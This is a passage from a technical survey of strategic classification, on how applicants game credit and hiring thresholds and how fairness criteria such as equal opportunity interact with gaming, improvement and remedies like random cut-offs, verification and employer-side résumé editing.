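| Asian | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.533 |

The gap between Caucasian and African-American borrowers grows from 13.6 points to 35.5, and to 55.6 when gaming is easier for African-American borrowers. The lender responds by raising the African-American threshold further. This lowers the chance of a loan for everyone in that group, including qualified people, who never game in this model.

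Zhang and colleagues had no data on what gaming costs, so they assumed that it averages 83% of the value of a loan, or 62.5% in the cheaper case. With evenly spread costs, the gap between Caucasian and African-American applicants reaches 74.3 points when the average cost is 50% and 87.1 points when it is 25%. The size of the effect depends heavily on guesses about costs.

The result also depends on how cautious the lender is. The figures are for a lender that breaks even when half of its borrowers repay. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that needed an 82% chance of repayment, and none of the four groups repays that often. Under Zhang and colleagues' model, such a lender would raise its threshold for every group, and the theorem about widening would not apply.

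### When anticipation narrows the gap

If both groups are below the dividing line, anticipating gaming can reduce the TPR gap. The lender raises both thresholds, and raises A's by more if gaming costs in A are low enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any gaming costs in group B, some costs in group A are low enough to narrow the gap or even give A the lower TPR.

One example has Hispanic and African-American borrowers and a lender that loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. The lender breaks even at a repayment rate of two-thirds, so both groups are below break-even. A lender that doesn't expect gaming gives Hispanic borrowers the higher true positive rate (TPR). For a lender that does expect it, the TPR gap shrinks and then reverses as the assumed cost of gaming for Hispanic borrowers falls.

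This is a poor kind of equality because both thresholds have gone up, leaving qualified people in both groups less likely to get a loan than under the naive rule. The gap closes only because their chances fall more in group A.

None of these lenders was trying to equalise true-positive rates (TPRs). In this model, a lender could do so by choosing thresholds that give equal TPRs on honest scores, because qualified people never change their scores. Zhang and colleagues also examine whether requiring equal rates would lead more people to game.

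### Why the models disagree

The three models give different answers partly because they describe different kinds of gaming.

| | Hu and colleagues | Milli and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | One for everybody | One for everybody | One per group |
| Who games | Anyone who needs to and can afford it | Anyone who needs to and can afford it | Only unqualified people |
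| Price of gaming | Rises with the distance moved | Rises with the improvement in apparent qualification | Fixed for each person |
| What the score reveals | Exactly who is qualified | The chance of being qualified | The chance of being qualified |
| Effect of anticipation on the threshold | Rises | Rises | Rises for mostly unqualified groups, falls for mostly qualified ones |
| Main harm to group B | Qualified people can't reach the threshold | Qualified people pay more | Qualified people face a higher threshold when their group games cheaply |

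The clearest disagreement is about what happens when gaming becomes easier for group B. Under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, more of B's qualified members can reach any given threshold, so their TPR rises unless the institution becomes stricter. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, qualified people gain nothing from gaming, and making it easier only makes the lender more suspicious of their group. A lender therefore can't tell which way the gap will move without knowing whether its qualified applicants game too.

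Creditworthy people probably do game their credit scores. Milli and colleagues note that they routinely take steps to improve their scores, such as opening new credit lines. Imitation fits fraud better, such as when an applicant uses a stolen identity.

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, both qualified and unqualified people can game, and each group still has its own threshold. Under fairly restrictive assumptions about the scores, they prove that an institution that anticipates gaming raises every group's threshold, even for a group in which most people are qualified. Unqualified people then game less, and qualified people game more because more of them need to. This agrees with Milli and colleagues about the burden, but group A no longer gets the lower threshold that made it better off in Zhang and colleagues' model.

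All three models in the table keep the share of qualified people in each group fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that equal error rates and equal precision therefore still conflict when base rates differ. The models also assume that each person's decision to game doesn't depend on what others do. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) drops that assumption for institutions that must treat similar people alike. Applicants to these institutions can copy someone similar who has already been accepted, so their best way of gaming depends on who else is in the population.

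## Whether equal opportunity encourages gaming or real improvement

A lender that must equalise true-positive rates across groups has to move its thresholds, which changes how many people find it worthwhile to game the rule. It also changes how many find it worthwhile to become qualified, so the constraint can change the population it is meant to treat fairly.

### When the constraint raises or lowers gaming

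In the earlier example of the model by Zhang and colleagues, qualified people score 60 on average and unqualified people 40. Unqualified people gain most from imitating qualified ones when the threshold is 50, so moving a group's threshold towards 50 encourages gaming, and moving it away in either direction discourages it.

The next table shows a lender that expects gaming, with and without equal opportunity. Mistakes and gaming cost the same as in that example. Scores have the same distributions in both groups, so equal TPRs require equal thresholds.

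| Population | Rule | Threshold (A, B) | Unqualified people who game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized groups; 70% of A and 30% of B qualified | No constraint | 38.5, 68.1 | 43%, 21% |
| | Equal opportunity | 40.7, 40.7 | 50%, 50% |
| A nine times as large as B; 95% of A and 40% of B qualified | No constraint | 32.5, 64.4 | 22%, 32% |
| | Equal opportunity | 35, 35 | 30%, 30% |

In the first population, equal opportunity increases gaming in both groups. In the second, it increases gaming in A and slightly reduces it in B. Group A is so large that the common threshold stays close to A's old one, while B's threshold drops from above 50 to below 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs whenever the more qualified group is large enough and qualified enough.

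Equal opportunity can't reduce gaming in both groups here. The two old thresholds were on opposite sides of 50, and the common threshold lies between them. For the group whose old threshold was on the same side of 50 as the common one, the threshold has moved closer to 50, so gaming in that group doesn't fall.

Equal opportunity can reduce gaming in both groups if accepting everyone would be profitable for the lender in both or unprofitable in both. One group has to be large, and accepting everyone in it has to come close to breaking even. Its threshold then starts near the level where gaming peaks, and the constraint moves it slightly away. The other group's threshold has to cross its own peak and end up far beyond it. With normally distributed scores, this can happen when the score separates qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the large group than in the small one.

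The constraint can also raise both groups' thresholds if gaming costs the lender enough. In one of Zhang and colleagues' synthetic examples, where 65% of one group and 60% of the other are qualified, this increased the share of unqualified people who gamed from 12.6% to 30.2% in the first group and from 10.5% to 13.6% in the second.

Demographic parity can reduce gaming in both groups even when they are on opposite sides of break-even and have the same score distributions. It requires a higher threshold for the more qualified group, so the two thresholds can cross the peak in opposite directions. But in simulations on the 2003 credit scores, demographic parity increased gaming among both African-American and Hispanic borrowers when gaming was very difficult. In most of these simulations, either fairness constraint increased gaming in one group and reduced it in the other.

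### How a naive lender can profit from the constraint

When applicants don't game the rule, a constraint cannot raise a lender's profit. When they do, a naive lender's thresholds are no longer the most profitable, and a constraint may happen to improve them. Zhang and colleagues found two such cases with Caucasian and Asian borrowers. The table gives the lender's average payoff per applicant after gaming.

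| Repayment rate needed to break even | Group | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Caucasian | −0.190 | −0.189 |
| 80% | Asian | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 75.6% | Caucasian | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 75.6% | Asian | 0.181 | 0.201 |

In the data, 75.8% of Caucasian and 80.4% of Asian borrowers repaid, yet among borrowers who would repay, Asian borrowers were approved less often (a lower TPR). Equal opportunity therefore lowered the Asian threshold and raised the Caucasian one. With a break-even rate of 80%, the Asian threshold was already below the point where applicants gain most from gaming, and the Caucasian threshold was above it. Both thresholds moved away from that point, so the lender lost less to gaming. The gains are small, especially among Caucasian borrowers, and depend on assumed gaming costs. A lender that anticipated gaming would have chosen better thresholds without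 the constraint.

### When people can become qualified

So far, the share of qualified people in each group has been fixed. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, let people decide whether to become qualified before they know what score they will get. Someone who invests faces the TPR instead of the FPR, so they invest if

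w(TPR − FPR) > C,

where w is what acceptance is worth and C is the cost of becoming qualified. The gain has the same form as the gain from gaming in Zhang and colleagues' model. A threshold that gives people the most reason to imitate the qualified also gives them the most reason to join them.

Employers' beliefs can then become self-fulfilling. Suppose groups A and B are identical, with the same score distributions as before. In each group, 10% of people can become qualified for less than 44% of what a job is worth to them, and 70% can do so for less than 64%. If an employer believes 70% of group A is qualified, it sets a threshold of 46, at which being qualified adds 64 percentage points to a person's chance of a job. So 70% become qualified, as the employer expected. If the employer believes only 10% of group B is qualified, it sets a threshold of 61, at which being qualified adds only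 44 points. So only 10% become qualified, which again matches the employer's belief.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether affirmative action breaks this cycle. They modelled affirmative action as equal acceptance rates, as in demographic parity. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, describe two possible outcomes, a "benign" one in which the stereotype disappears and both groups end up equally represented, and a "patronising" one in which the stereotype persists.

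The patronising outcome can arise in the example, where the employer accepts 73% of group A. If it leaves A's threshold alone and still expects 10% of B to be qualified, it has to lower B's threshold to about 35 to accept 73% of that group too. Most unqualified people in B then get in, so being qualified raises a person's chance of acceptance by only 29 percentage points, and fewer than 10% of B invest in becoming qualified. Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can lead employers to believe, correctly, that two groups are unequally productive, even though the groups started out equal.

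Equal opportunity would work better here. Because the distribution of scores depends on whether applicants are qualified and not on their group, equal true positive rates require the same threshold for both groups. With equal-sized groups, an employer who expects 40% of all applicants to be qualified would set it at 52. Being qualified would then raise anyone's chance of being hired by 67 percentage points, and at least 70% of each group would invest in becoming qualified. Both groups could still remain at a low level of investment if employers expected few applicants from either group to be qualified.

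### When the same score means different things

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that scores relate to qualification in the same way in both groups. In one version of their model, qualified people in group B can have any score from 0.5 to 1 and unqualified people any score below 0.5, while in group A the dividing line is 0.7. Suppose the groups are equally large, accepting an unqualified person is as bad for the institution as rejecting a qualified one, and the cost of becoming qualified ranges evenly from zero to twice what acceptance is worth. Then at most half of each group would invest in becoming qualified. The institution uses one threshold for everyone and keeps adjusting it as people respond. This process can settle at any of three thresholds.

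| Threshold | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Share who become qualified (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100%, 100% | 29%, 0% | 36%, 50% |
| 0.58 | 100%, 83% | 17%, 0% | 42%, 42% |
| 0.70 | 100%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 30% |

Only the first and last thresholds are stable. At the middle threshold both groups invest equally, but any small disturbance pushes the institution towards one of the others.

Equal opportunity holds at 0.50, where group B has the strongest possible reason to invest. Group A has a weaker reason because 29% of its unqualified members get in anyway. The groups invest equally only at 0.58, where equal opportunity fails. Equal true positive rates therefore don't give both groups the same incentive unless their false positive rates are equal too.

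With separate thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, the institution would make no mistakes and half of each group would invest. Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules always help in this way if each group has a rule that classifies it perfectly. When no such rule exists, separate rules can keep a group's investment low, as in Coate and Loury's model. In simulations on the 2003 credit scores, separate profit-maximising rules changed the share of qualified people by less than 3 percentage points, raising it among white and Asian people and lowering it among Black and Hispanic people. Other assumptions about costs produced much larger effects, and which group did worse depended on how many of its members were qualified at the start.

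Liu and colleagues also studied subsidies that make it cheaper for a disadvantaged group to become qualified. These generally raised the share of qualified people in that group, though large subsidies sometimes led people in other groups to invest less in becoming qualified. By contrast, the subsidies for gaming that Hu and colleagues studied could leave both groups worse off.

### Equal error rates as an incentive to act well

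Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, argue for equal error rates without appealing to fairness. In their model, a court wants as little crime as possible. People decide whether to commit a crime by weighing what they would gain against the risk of punishment, and groups differ in circumstances such as access to legal work. The court sees imperfect evidence that depends on what a person did but not on their group.

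In the court example, being innocent counts as being qualified, and acquittal counts as acceptance. The deterrent to crime is the difference between an innocent person's chance of acquittal and a guilty person's. Evidence relates to guilt in the same way in both groups, so the same standard of evidence makes this difference largest for each. The court therefore satisfies equalised odds, and so equal opportunity, just by trying to reduce crime.

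A court that only wanted accurate verdicts would require less evidence to convict people from a group with more crime. Jung and colleagues object that people can't control their group's crime rate, so using it weakens their reason to obey the law. The employer example has the same problem. The employer took group membership into account and chose thresholds of 46 and 61, at which being qualified added 64 points in group A and 44 in group B. With a threshold of 50 for everyone, being qualified would have added 68 points in both groups.

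This is a direct reply to Corbett-Davies and Goel, who favor applying the same risk threshold to everyone. They assume that the rule doesn't affect behavior. If it does, a common risk threshold can lead to more crime than equalizing error rates would. Jung and colleagues add that a regulator can compare error rates without identifying borderline cases in each group, although it would still need to know who was really guilty.

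The result also holds when the police decide whom to investigate, but then the error rates are equal only among the people they investigate. The result can fail if the evidence is more reliable for one group. If the evidence were perfect for group A and imperfect for group B, the court would make no mistakes in A and some in B. Jung and colleagues identify conditions under which the best rule still gives both groups the same deterrent, and others under which equalising one of the error rates works better than equalising the deterrent.

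### Changing what acceptance is worth

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal behavior, because obeying the rules may be harder for one group. If the groups end up with different shares of qualified people, equal error rates still conflict with equal precision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, from April 2026, shows that an institution can avoid this conflict if it can change how much a person gains from a favorable decision.

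As in Jung and colleagues' model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, knowing what it will cost them. However, both the costs and the reliability of the score can differ between groups. The paper's main theorem states that some combination of rule and stakes always gives both groups the same TPR, FPR and precision, without discouraging anyone from complying. The proof has two steps:

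1. The institution makes some decisions at random so that both groups have the same TPR and FPR.
2. It adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each complies. With equal error rates and equal shares of qualified people, precision is equal too.

Suppose the first step produces a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. The cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars in both groups, and its mean is zero in group A and 1,000 dollars in group B. (People with negative costs would comply without any reward.) If acceptance is worth 1,000 dollars to everyone, complying is worth 500 dollars on average before costs, because it raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%. So 69% of A and 31% of B comply, and precision is 86% in A and 54% in B. The institution could raise B's compliance and precision to A's levels by making acceptance worth 3,000 dollars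 in group B.

Unequal stakes are unavoidable if costs are higher throughout group B, as they are here. Otherwise, the same stakes for everyone may produce equal compliance. If the standard deviation of costs in A were 2,000 dollars, 84% of each group would have costs below 2,000 dollars. Making acceptance worth 4,000 dollars to everyone would then get 84% of each group to comply. In other cases, the share of people with costs below a given value is the same in both groups only when that value is negative, so the institution could equalise behavior only by penalising people who comply. In one of the paper's examples, this cuts compliance from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

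The theorem goes further than Jung and colleagues' result because it allows different evidence for each group and achieves equal precision. But the court in their model chose equal error rates because doing so served its own purpose, whereas the 2026 paper proves only that a suitable scheme exists, and an institution may have no reason to adopt it. A lender could change the stakes through its interest rates, but setting those by race would raise the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

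### Choosing between gaming and improving

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, both qualified and unqualified people can choose to game or improve, and they know their own score when they choose. Anyone who improves is certain to become qualified. The main simulations set the burden of gaming at 20% of the value of acceptance and the burden of improvement at 30%. On a 100-point scale, gaming adds 7 to 45 points, and improvement adds 45 to 85 for someone unqualified.

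For an unqualified person who needs up to 45 more points, improvement always works. Gaming takes less effort but can fail, so it is the better choice only if its chance of failing is below 10%. With these numbers, that means needing less than about 11.5 points. Unqualified people just below the threshold therefore game, while those further away improve. For example, an unqualified applicant with a score of 30 would improve if the threshold were 60 but game if it were 40.

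This creates a problem for equal opportunity, because a lender usually satisfies it by lowering group B's threshold and raising group A's. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that, under certain conditions on the scores and thresholds, fewer people in B then improve and more of its unqualified members game. The opposite happens in A. Both groups can improve or game in the same ways and with the same effort, so the difference comes only from their scores and their shares of qualified people.

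In a simulation using the credit scores of Caucasian and African-American borrowers, fewer African-American borrowers ended up qualified when a naive lender adopted equal opportunity or demographic parity than when it had no constraint. A lender that anticipated how borrowers would respond to its rule produced more qualified people in both groups than the naive lender did, with or without either constraint. Because nearly everyone had become qualified, it could meet either criterion with only small changes to its thresholds.

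The theorem also applies to anticipating lenders, so anticipation doesn't remove the problem in principle. The milder effect comes from simulations in which improvement raises scores by very large amounts. The evidence showed modest average gains of 45 to 85 points on a scale from 300 to 850, but Alhanouti and Naghizadeh modeled them as gains of 45% to 85% of the range. They had made the same kind of conversion for gaming. When they made improvement so difficult that no one chose it, the anticipating lender had to change its thresholds much more to meet the criteria and earned less.

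The finding that anticipation encourages improvement also has limits. If most of a group is unqualified and its scores don't meet the theorem's conditions, the anticipating lender may set such a high threshold that fewer unqualified people improve than under a naive lender.

### Conclusions that hold across the models

In these models, whether equal opportunity encourages or discourages good behavior depends on where a group's threshold starts and how far it moves. In the employer example, lowering group B's threshold from 61 to 46 would give more people a reason to become qualified, but lowering it to 35 would leave them with less reason than before. Lowering a threshold too far is a danger in both Coate and Loury's model and Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's, although the two models describe different kinds of behavior.

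The advice to move thresholds away from the middle to deter gaming doesn't apply in Jung and colleagues' model. Zhang and colleagues' lender benefits from doing this because nobody in their model can become qualified. Jung and colleagues' court wants a threshold in the middle because that gives people the most to gain from behaving well. An institution that faces both imitation and real investment can't use the threshold alone to discourage one without discouraging the other.

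In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, gaming adds fewer points than improvement, so the lender can set a threshold high enough that some applicants can reach it only by improving. If gaming took less effort than improvement and added just as many points, nobody would improve at any threshold.

When people invest before they know their score, equal true-positive rates give two groups the same incentive to invest only if their false-positive rates are also equal. The false-positive rates are equal in the employer example, because scores work the same way in both groups and equal true-positive rates therefore lead to a common threshold. In Liu and colleagues' example, the same score means different things in each group, so the false-positive rates differ. When people already know their score, even equalised odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups, doesn't guarantee the same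 incentive, because each person's choice depends on how far they are from the threshold.

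## Ways to keep true-positive rates equal under gaming

In the running example, a lender publishes thresholds of 60 for group A and 50 for group B, which would give both groups a true-positive rate of 50% if nobody gamed. But members of A can add 10 points by gaming and members of B only 5, so A's rate rises to 84.1% and B's to 69.1%. Researchers have proposed several ways to close a gap like this, which differ in what the lender has to know and whom they leave worse off.

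### Resetting the thresholds

The simplest repair is to raise each group's threshold by the number of points its members can add by gaming. With published thresholds of 70 for A and 55 for B, the effective thresholds return to 60 and 50, and both TPRs return to 50%. This assumes that everyone who needs to game does so. A qualified member of A who doesn't game has only a 15.9% chance of a loan, and one in B has a 30.9% chance.

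A lender won't find these thresholds immediately by retraining on recent records. Applicants who game stop at exactly 60, so last year's records for group A contain a cluster of scores at 60 and honest scores above it. Based on those records, a threshold of 61 would accept 46% of A's qualified applicants. But when the lender publishes 61, most of the applicants at 60 move up to 61, and the real rate is 81.6%. A lender that added a point each year until the rate fell to 50% would need ten years to reach 70. It would also have to know how many good payers it was rejecting.

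The lender can take a shortcut if it still has honest scores from before it published the rule. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are qualified, and unqualified applicants average 40 in A and 30 in B, as before. After gaming, the lender accepts 50% of A and 37.9% of B. In the old records, 50% of A scored at least 50 and 37.9% of B scored at least 45. The effective thresholds must therefore be 50 and 45, so A gained 10 points and B gained 5. The lender can work this out without knowing who would have repaid, as long as the same kinds of people are still applying.

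If only half of A's applicants game, the shortcut puts the group's gain at about 5 points, so the lender raises A's threshold to 65, which brings the group's TPR back to 50%. But qualified applicants who game have a 69% chance of a loan, compared with 31% for those who don't. Equal opportunity doesn't account for this difference because it only compares rates between groups.

### Accepting more people

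The lender could instead leave A's threshold at 60 and lower B's from 50 to 45. The next table compares the three options. A loan is worth 500 dollars, and a point costs 50 dollars in A and 100 dollars in B. The last column gives the social burden, the average price that qualified people face.

| Thresholds (A, B) | TPR after gaming (A, B) | FPR after gaming (A, B) | Burden (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
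| 60, 50 (naive) | 84.1%, 69.1% | 15.9%, 6.7% | $199, $399 |
| 70, 55 (reset) | 50%, 50% | 2.3%, 2.3% | $542, $698 |
| 60, 45 (inclusive) | 84.1%, 84.1% | 15.9%, 15.9% | $199, $198 |

The inclusive thresholds equalise both error rates and, in this case, almost equalise the burden too. They also keep TPRs closer to equal if the lender has underestimated gaming. If both groups could add twice as many points as the lender assumed, the TPR gap would be about 4 percentage points under the inclusive thresholds and 15 under the reset ones.

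The inclusive thresholds also lead to more defaults. If each group has 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified applicants, they bring in 341 more good payers per group than the reset thresholds, but also 136 more defaulters. The lender gains from this only if a default costs it less than about 2.5 times what a good loan earns. Defaulting also harms the borrowers, and an employer with only five interviews to offer can't accept more people.

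A lender that must use one threshold for everyone has a harder choice. At a threshold of 60, the TPRs after gaming are 84.1% for A and 30.9% for B. Lowering the threshold to 40 raises the TPRs to 99.9% and 93.3%, but the lender then also approves 84% of A's defaulters and 31% of B's. Experiments by Estornell and colleagues suggest that accepting more people is the safer way to narrow a gap, but few lenders could afford a threshold this low. In some of the models described earlier, a very low threshold would also give people less reason to become qualified.

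### Limiting the difference in cost

With the reset thresholds, both groups have the same TPR, but qualified people in B face a price 156 dollars higher than those in A. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, proposed limiting this difference directly. They see gaming partly as recourse, a way for people to overturn a wrong decision.

In one example from Keswani and Celis, two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit each receive a 1,200-dollar stimulus payment. The first uses all of it to pay off debt, while the second saves half. The first ends up with the higher credit score, although the two are arguably about equally likely to repay a loan. If the second person is then refused a loan, moving the savings to the card would correct a mistake. Keswani and Celis want this kind of correction to be no harder for one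 group than for another.

Their main theorem links the difference in cost to the difference in acceptance rates, among qualified people or any other part of the population. Suppose the thresholds give equal TPRs on honest scores, so that the lender would reject the same share r of qualified people in each group. If every point costs the same within a group, the theorem reduces to

burden in B − burden in A = r × (k_B d_B − k_A d_A),

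where k is the price of a point and d is how far, on average, the rejected qualified people fall short of the threshold. At thresholds of 60 and 50, r is one half and d is about 8 points in both groups, so prices of 50 and 100 dollars lead to a difference of about 200 dollars. Equal prices would not guarantee equal burdens either. If B's scores were twice as spread out, d would be 16 points in B, and the difference would be 200 dollars even if a point cost 50 dollars in both groups.

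When the price of a point varies, the theorem gives an upper and a lower bound. Suppose the lender knows only that a point costs between 40 and 60 dollars in A and between 80 and 120 in B. The difference at thresholds of 60 and 50 is then between 80 and 319 dollars. The lender picks the most accurate pair of thresholds whose upper bound is within its limit. It doesn't need to know each person's costs, but wide bounds make the rule conservative, and it may favour B.

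Keswani and Celis tested the idea on the 2003 credit scores of about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black borrowers, rescaled to run from 1 to 100. They tried all 10,000 pairs of whole-number thresholds and assumed that gaining a point was equally hard in both groups. Even among pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, the average score increase needed for acceptance ranged from 12 points lower for Black borrowers to 30 points higher. The most accurate rule that met the limit for borrowers who would repay was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for the best rule without a limit.

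The second test used census data on about 251,000 Californians and assumed that any change cost Black people twice as much as it cost white people. A constraint on acceptance rates closed an 11-point gap but removed only half of the difference in cost. The cost constraint removed nearly all of that difference and lowered accuracy from 84% to 82%, but it left Black people's acceptance rate 24 points above white people's.

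A constraint on cost can't replace a constraint on the TPR. In the running example, thresholds of 80 for A and 59 for B give both groups a burden of about 1,000 dollars, yet after gaming the TPRs are 16% and 34%. A lender could impose both constraints, but with one threshold for each of the two groups, two exact constraints normally fix both thresholds, so the lender can't adjust them to limit its losses. The method also needs a separate threshold for each group, which American law often forbids. Keswani and Celis acknowledge that cheaper recourse can also lead to more gaming.

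### Protecting the group with the most errors

In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) propose that the institution make the highest group error rate after gaming as low as possible, without requiring the groups' rates to be equal. The institution then has no reason to make predictions worse for one group unless doing so helps the group with the highest error rate.

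For separable costs, their algorithm is close to an exhaustive search. In the case of a single score, it works like this:

1. For each person in the data, calculate the highest score they could afford to reach.
2. Treat each of these scores as a possible threshold. No others need testing, because moving the threshold between two neighbouring scores changes nobody's result.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate every group's error rate after gaming.
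4. Choose the threshold with the lowest worst-group error, or choose the most accurate of those that come close to it.

The general version allows groups to differ in which feature changes cost them more. It sets one threshold on each group's cost scale, and an applicant must pass all of them to be accepted. With 1,000 people in the data, choosing the thresholds means testing about a million combinations for two groups and a billion for three. Diana and colleagues prove that if the smallest group in the data is large enough, the result is, with high probability, within a chosen margin of the best that any classifier could achieve. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many people.

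When costs aren't separable, the institution can use a version of the reductions method by Agarwal and colleagues, built on an algorithm that can already train a classifier for people who game. The institution draws one classifier from the resulting collection and publishes it before anyone responds. If people had to respond before the draw, their choices would depend on the whole collection, and the problem would lose the convexity that makes it solvable.

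The finished rule doesn't use an applicant's group, which is a legal advantage over separate thresholds for each group. But the institution has to know how hard it is for applicants in each group to game the rule. In experiments on real data with simulated gaming, the method had a lower worst-group error than classifiers that ignored gaming and than a simple post-processing method.

But two groups can have equal error rates and still have unequal TPRs. In the earlier example where both groups had the same honest scores but A could add 10 points and B only 5, the most accurate common threshold was 57.5. This threshold is also the best by the minimax standard, with an error rate of 16.6% in each group. Yet the TPR is 89.4% in A and 77.3% in B, because more of A's errors are loans to defaulters and more of B's are rejections of good payers. The institution can't fix this by counting only rejections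 of qualified people as errors, since it would then do best by accepting everyone.

### Giving every applicant the same help

If the groups differ because some applicants have better tools, an employer can provide the tool itself. Cohen, Hsieh, Hong and Shen (2025) proposed this in *Two Tickets are Better than One* for résumés that applicants polish with language models. The employer runs every résumé it receives through an editing model and considers both the original and the edited version, so each candidate has two chances to pass.

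Suppose a qualified candidate's résumé passes the screen 60% of the time after a good edit and 30% of the time without one, and only group A has a good editing tool. The true-positive rates are then 60% for A and 30% for B. If the employer also edits each submitted résumé and accepts the candidate when either version passes, and the two versions pass or fail independently, the rates rise to 84% and 72%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 12. Editing an already polished résumé may change very little, which would narrow the gap further. If it changed nothing, and an edit never hurt, both groups would have a rate of 60%.

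More edits shrink the gap further. With n edits by the employer, it is

0.3 × 0.4ⁿ,

which is 1.9 points for three edits and approaches zero as n grows. What the candidate did before applying then hardly matters.

Extra chances help unqualified candidates too. If each version of an unqualified candidate's résumé has a 10% chance of passing, two versions raise the chance to 19% and four to 34%. The scheme therefore works best with a screen so strict that unqualified candidates fail however often the employer edits their résumés, but such a screen may also reject many qualified ones.

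The employer needs an editing tool about as good as the best one applicants use, but it doesn't need to know anyone's group or how much effort or money gaming takes. If the same model did the editing and the screening, every candidate would have a version in a style the model rates highly, which might remove much of the advantage that Xu and colleagues found for candidates who happened to use the employer's model. The scheme makes less sense when the employer wants to know how well somebody writes, and good writers who don't use AI would lose an advantage they had earned. An editing model might also add experience that the candidate doesn't have.

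### Random cut-offs and noisy scores

A sharp threshold makes gaming attractive because a few points can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, studied rules under which the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score.

In the running example, a point costs members of A 50 dollars and a loan is worth 500 dollars, so a point is worth buying only if it raises the chance of a loan by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose the lender waits until people have applied and then draws each person's cut-off at random, between 55 and 65 for group A and between 45 and 55 for group B. Each point within those ranges adds exactly 10 percentage points, so nobody in either group gains by gaming. Both TPRs stay at 50%, their level on honest scores, and both FPRs are 2.7%. The reset thresholds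 had a lower FPR of 2.3%, but under them qualified people had to pay for points to be accepted, and honest ones were usually rejected.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version for a single score. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort qualified people put into gaming. If lowering a score takes no effort, and one large move never takes more effort than the smaller moves that add up to it, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to change their score. If two equally qualified groups each had their own best rule, the group that found gaming harder would do better, because the lender could use a steeper slope for it without tempting anyone to game.

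The first obstacle is that the lender will want to break its promise to use a random cut-off, because once everybody is honest, a fixed cut-off of 60 for A is more accurate. If applicants expect the lender to switch, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. The law may also require identical decisions for applicants with identical features.

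Competition between lenders can make gaming profitable again. If applicants need only one loan and can apply to two such lenders, an extra point can add nearly 20 percentage points to their overall chance of getting one. Both lenders would have to make their slopes about half as steep to keep gaming unprofitable, and neither has much reason to do this alone.

Adding noise to the scores can have a similar effect, and the lender can't easily undo it. If the lender sees each score with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 points, a fixed threshold of 60 works almost like a random threshold, and no extra point raises the chance of acceptance by more than 10 percentage points. A regulator could create this noise by restricting the information lenders receive. But applicants must not be able to request a new score, or they would keep trying until they got lucky.

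In Braverman and Garg's examples, the groups are equally qualified but have different gaming costs. Without noise, the smaller group is always classified less accurately, whether gaming is easier or harder for it, because the institution fits its rule to the larger group. The right amount of noise equalises accuracy across groups and sometimes raises it overall. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal true-positive rates, as the minimax example showed.

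Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, also use random thresholds, but their aim is to give similar people similar chances of acceptance. Under a fixed threshold of 60, someone in A with an honest score of 50 can just reach it by gaming, while someone with 49.9 can't. These two nearly identical people get opposite results, which violates individual fairness however loosely the lender defines it. Zuo and Khalili limit the probability that the lender draws a threshold from any narrow range. If that probability is at most 10% for every one-point range, a one-point difference in honest scores changes the chance of acceptance by at most 10 percentage points. The lender can find the most accurate distribution within this limit by linear programming, a standard and usually fast method.

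In their model, people respond after they learn the threshold, so the randomness doesn't discourage gaming. It doesn't equalise true-positive rates either. The next table gives results from their tests with simulated gaming. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 by combining precision with the true-positive rate.

| Data | Rule | F1 | TPR gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed threshold | 0.986 | 1.6 points |
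| Credit scores | Random, strictest limit | 0.975 | 2.6 points |
| Law school | Fixed threshold | 0.680 | 35.0 points |
| Law school | Random, loosest limit | 0.587 | 43.3 points |
| Law school | Random, strictest limit | 0.545 | 30.9 points |

The change on the credit scores is within normal variation between runs. On the law school data, the gap first widened and then narrowed as the limit became stricter, and accuracy fell throughout. Zuo and Khalili show that the lender can add equal opportunity as another constraint, with a separate distribution of thresholds for each group. Their main experiments with a group constraint used demographic parity, which cut the difference in acceptance rates on the credit data to 5 points but lowered F1 to 0.756.

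### Checking claims and dropping features

An institution can also make gaming harder. Suppose applicants in the running example raise their scores by misreporting their income, and the lender checks a random half of applications and refuses anyone it catches. A false claim now succeeds only half the time, so it is worth 250 dollars instead of 500. Members of A will add at most 5 points and members of B 2.5, and the lender will catch half of those who misreport. At the original thresholds of 60 and 50, the TPRs are 59.6% and 54.9%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 15. If the lender checks everyone, nobody can misreport and both rates are 50%.

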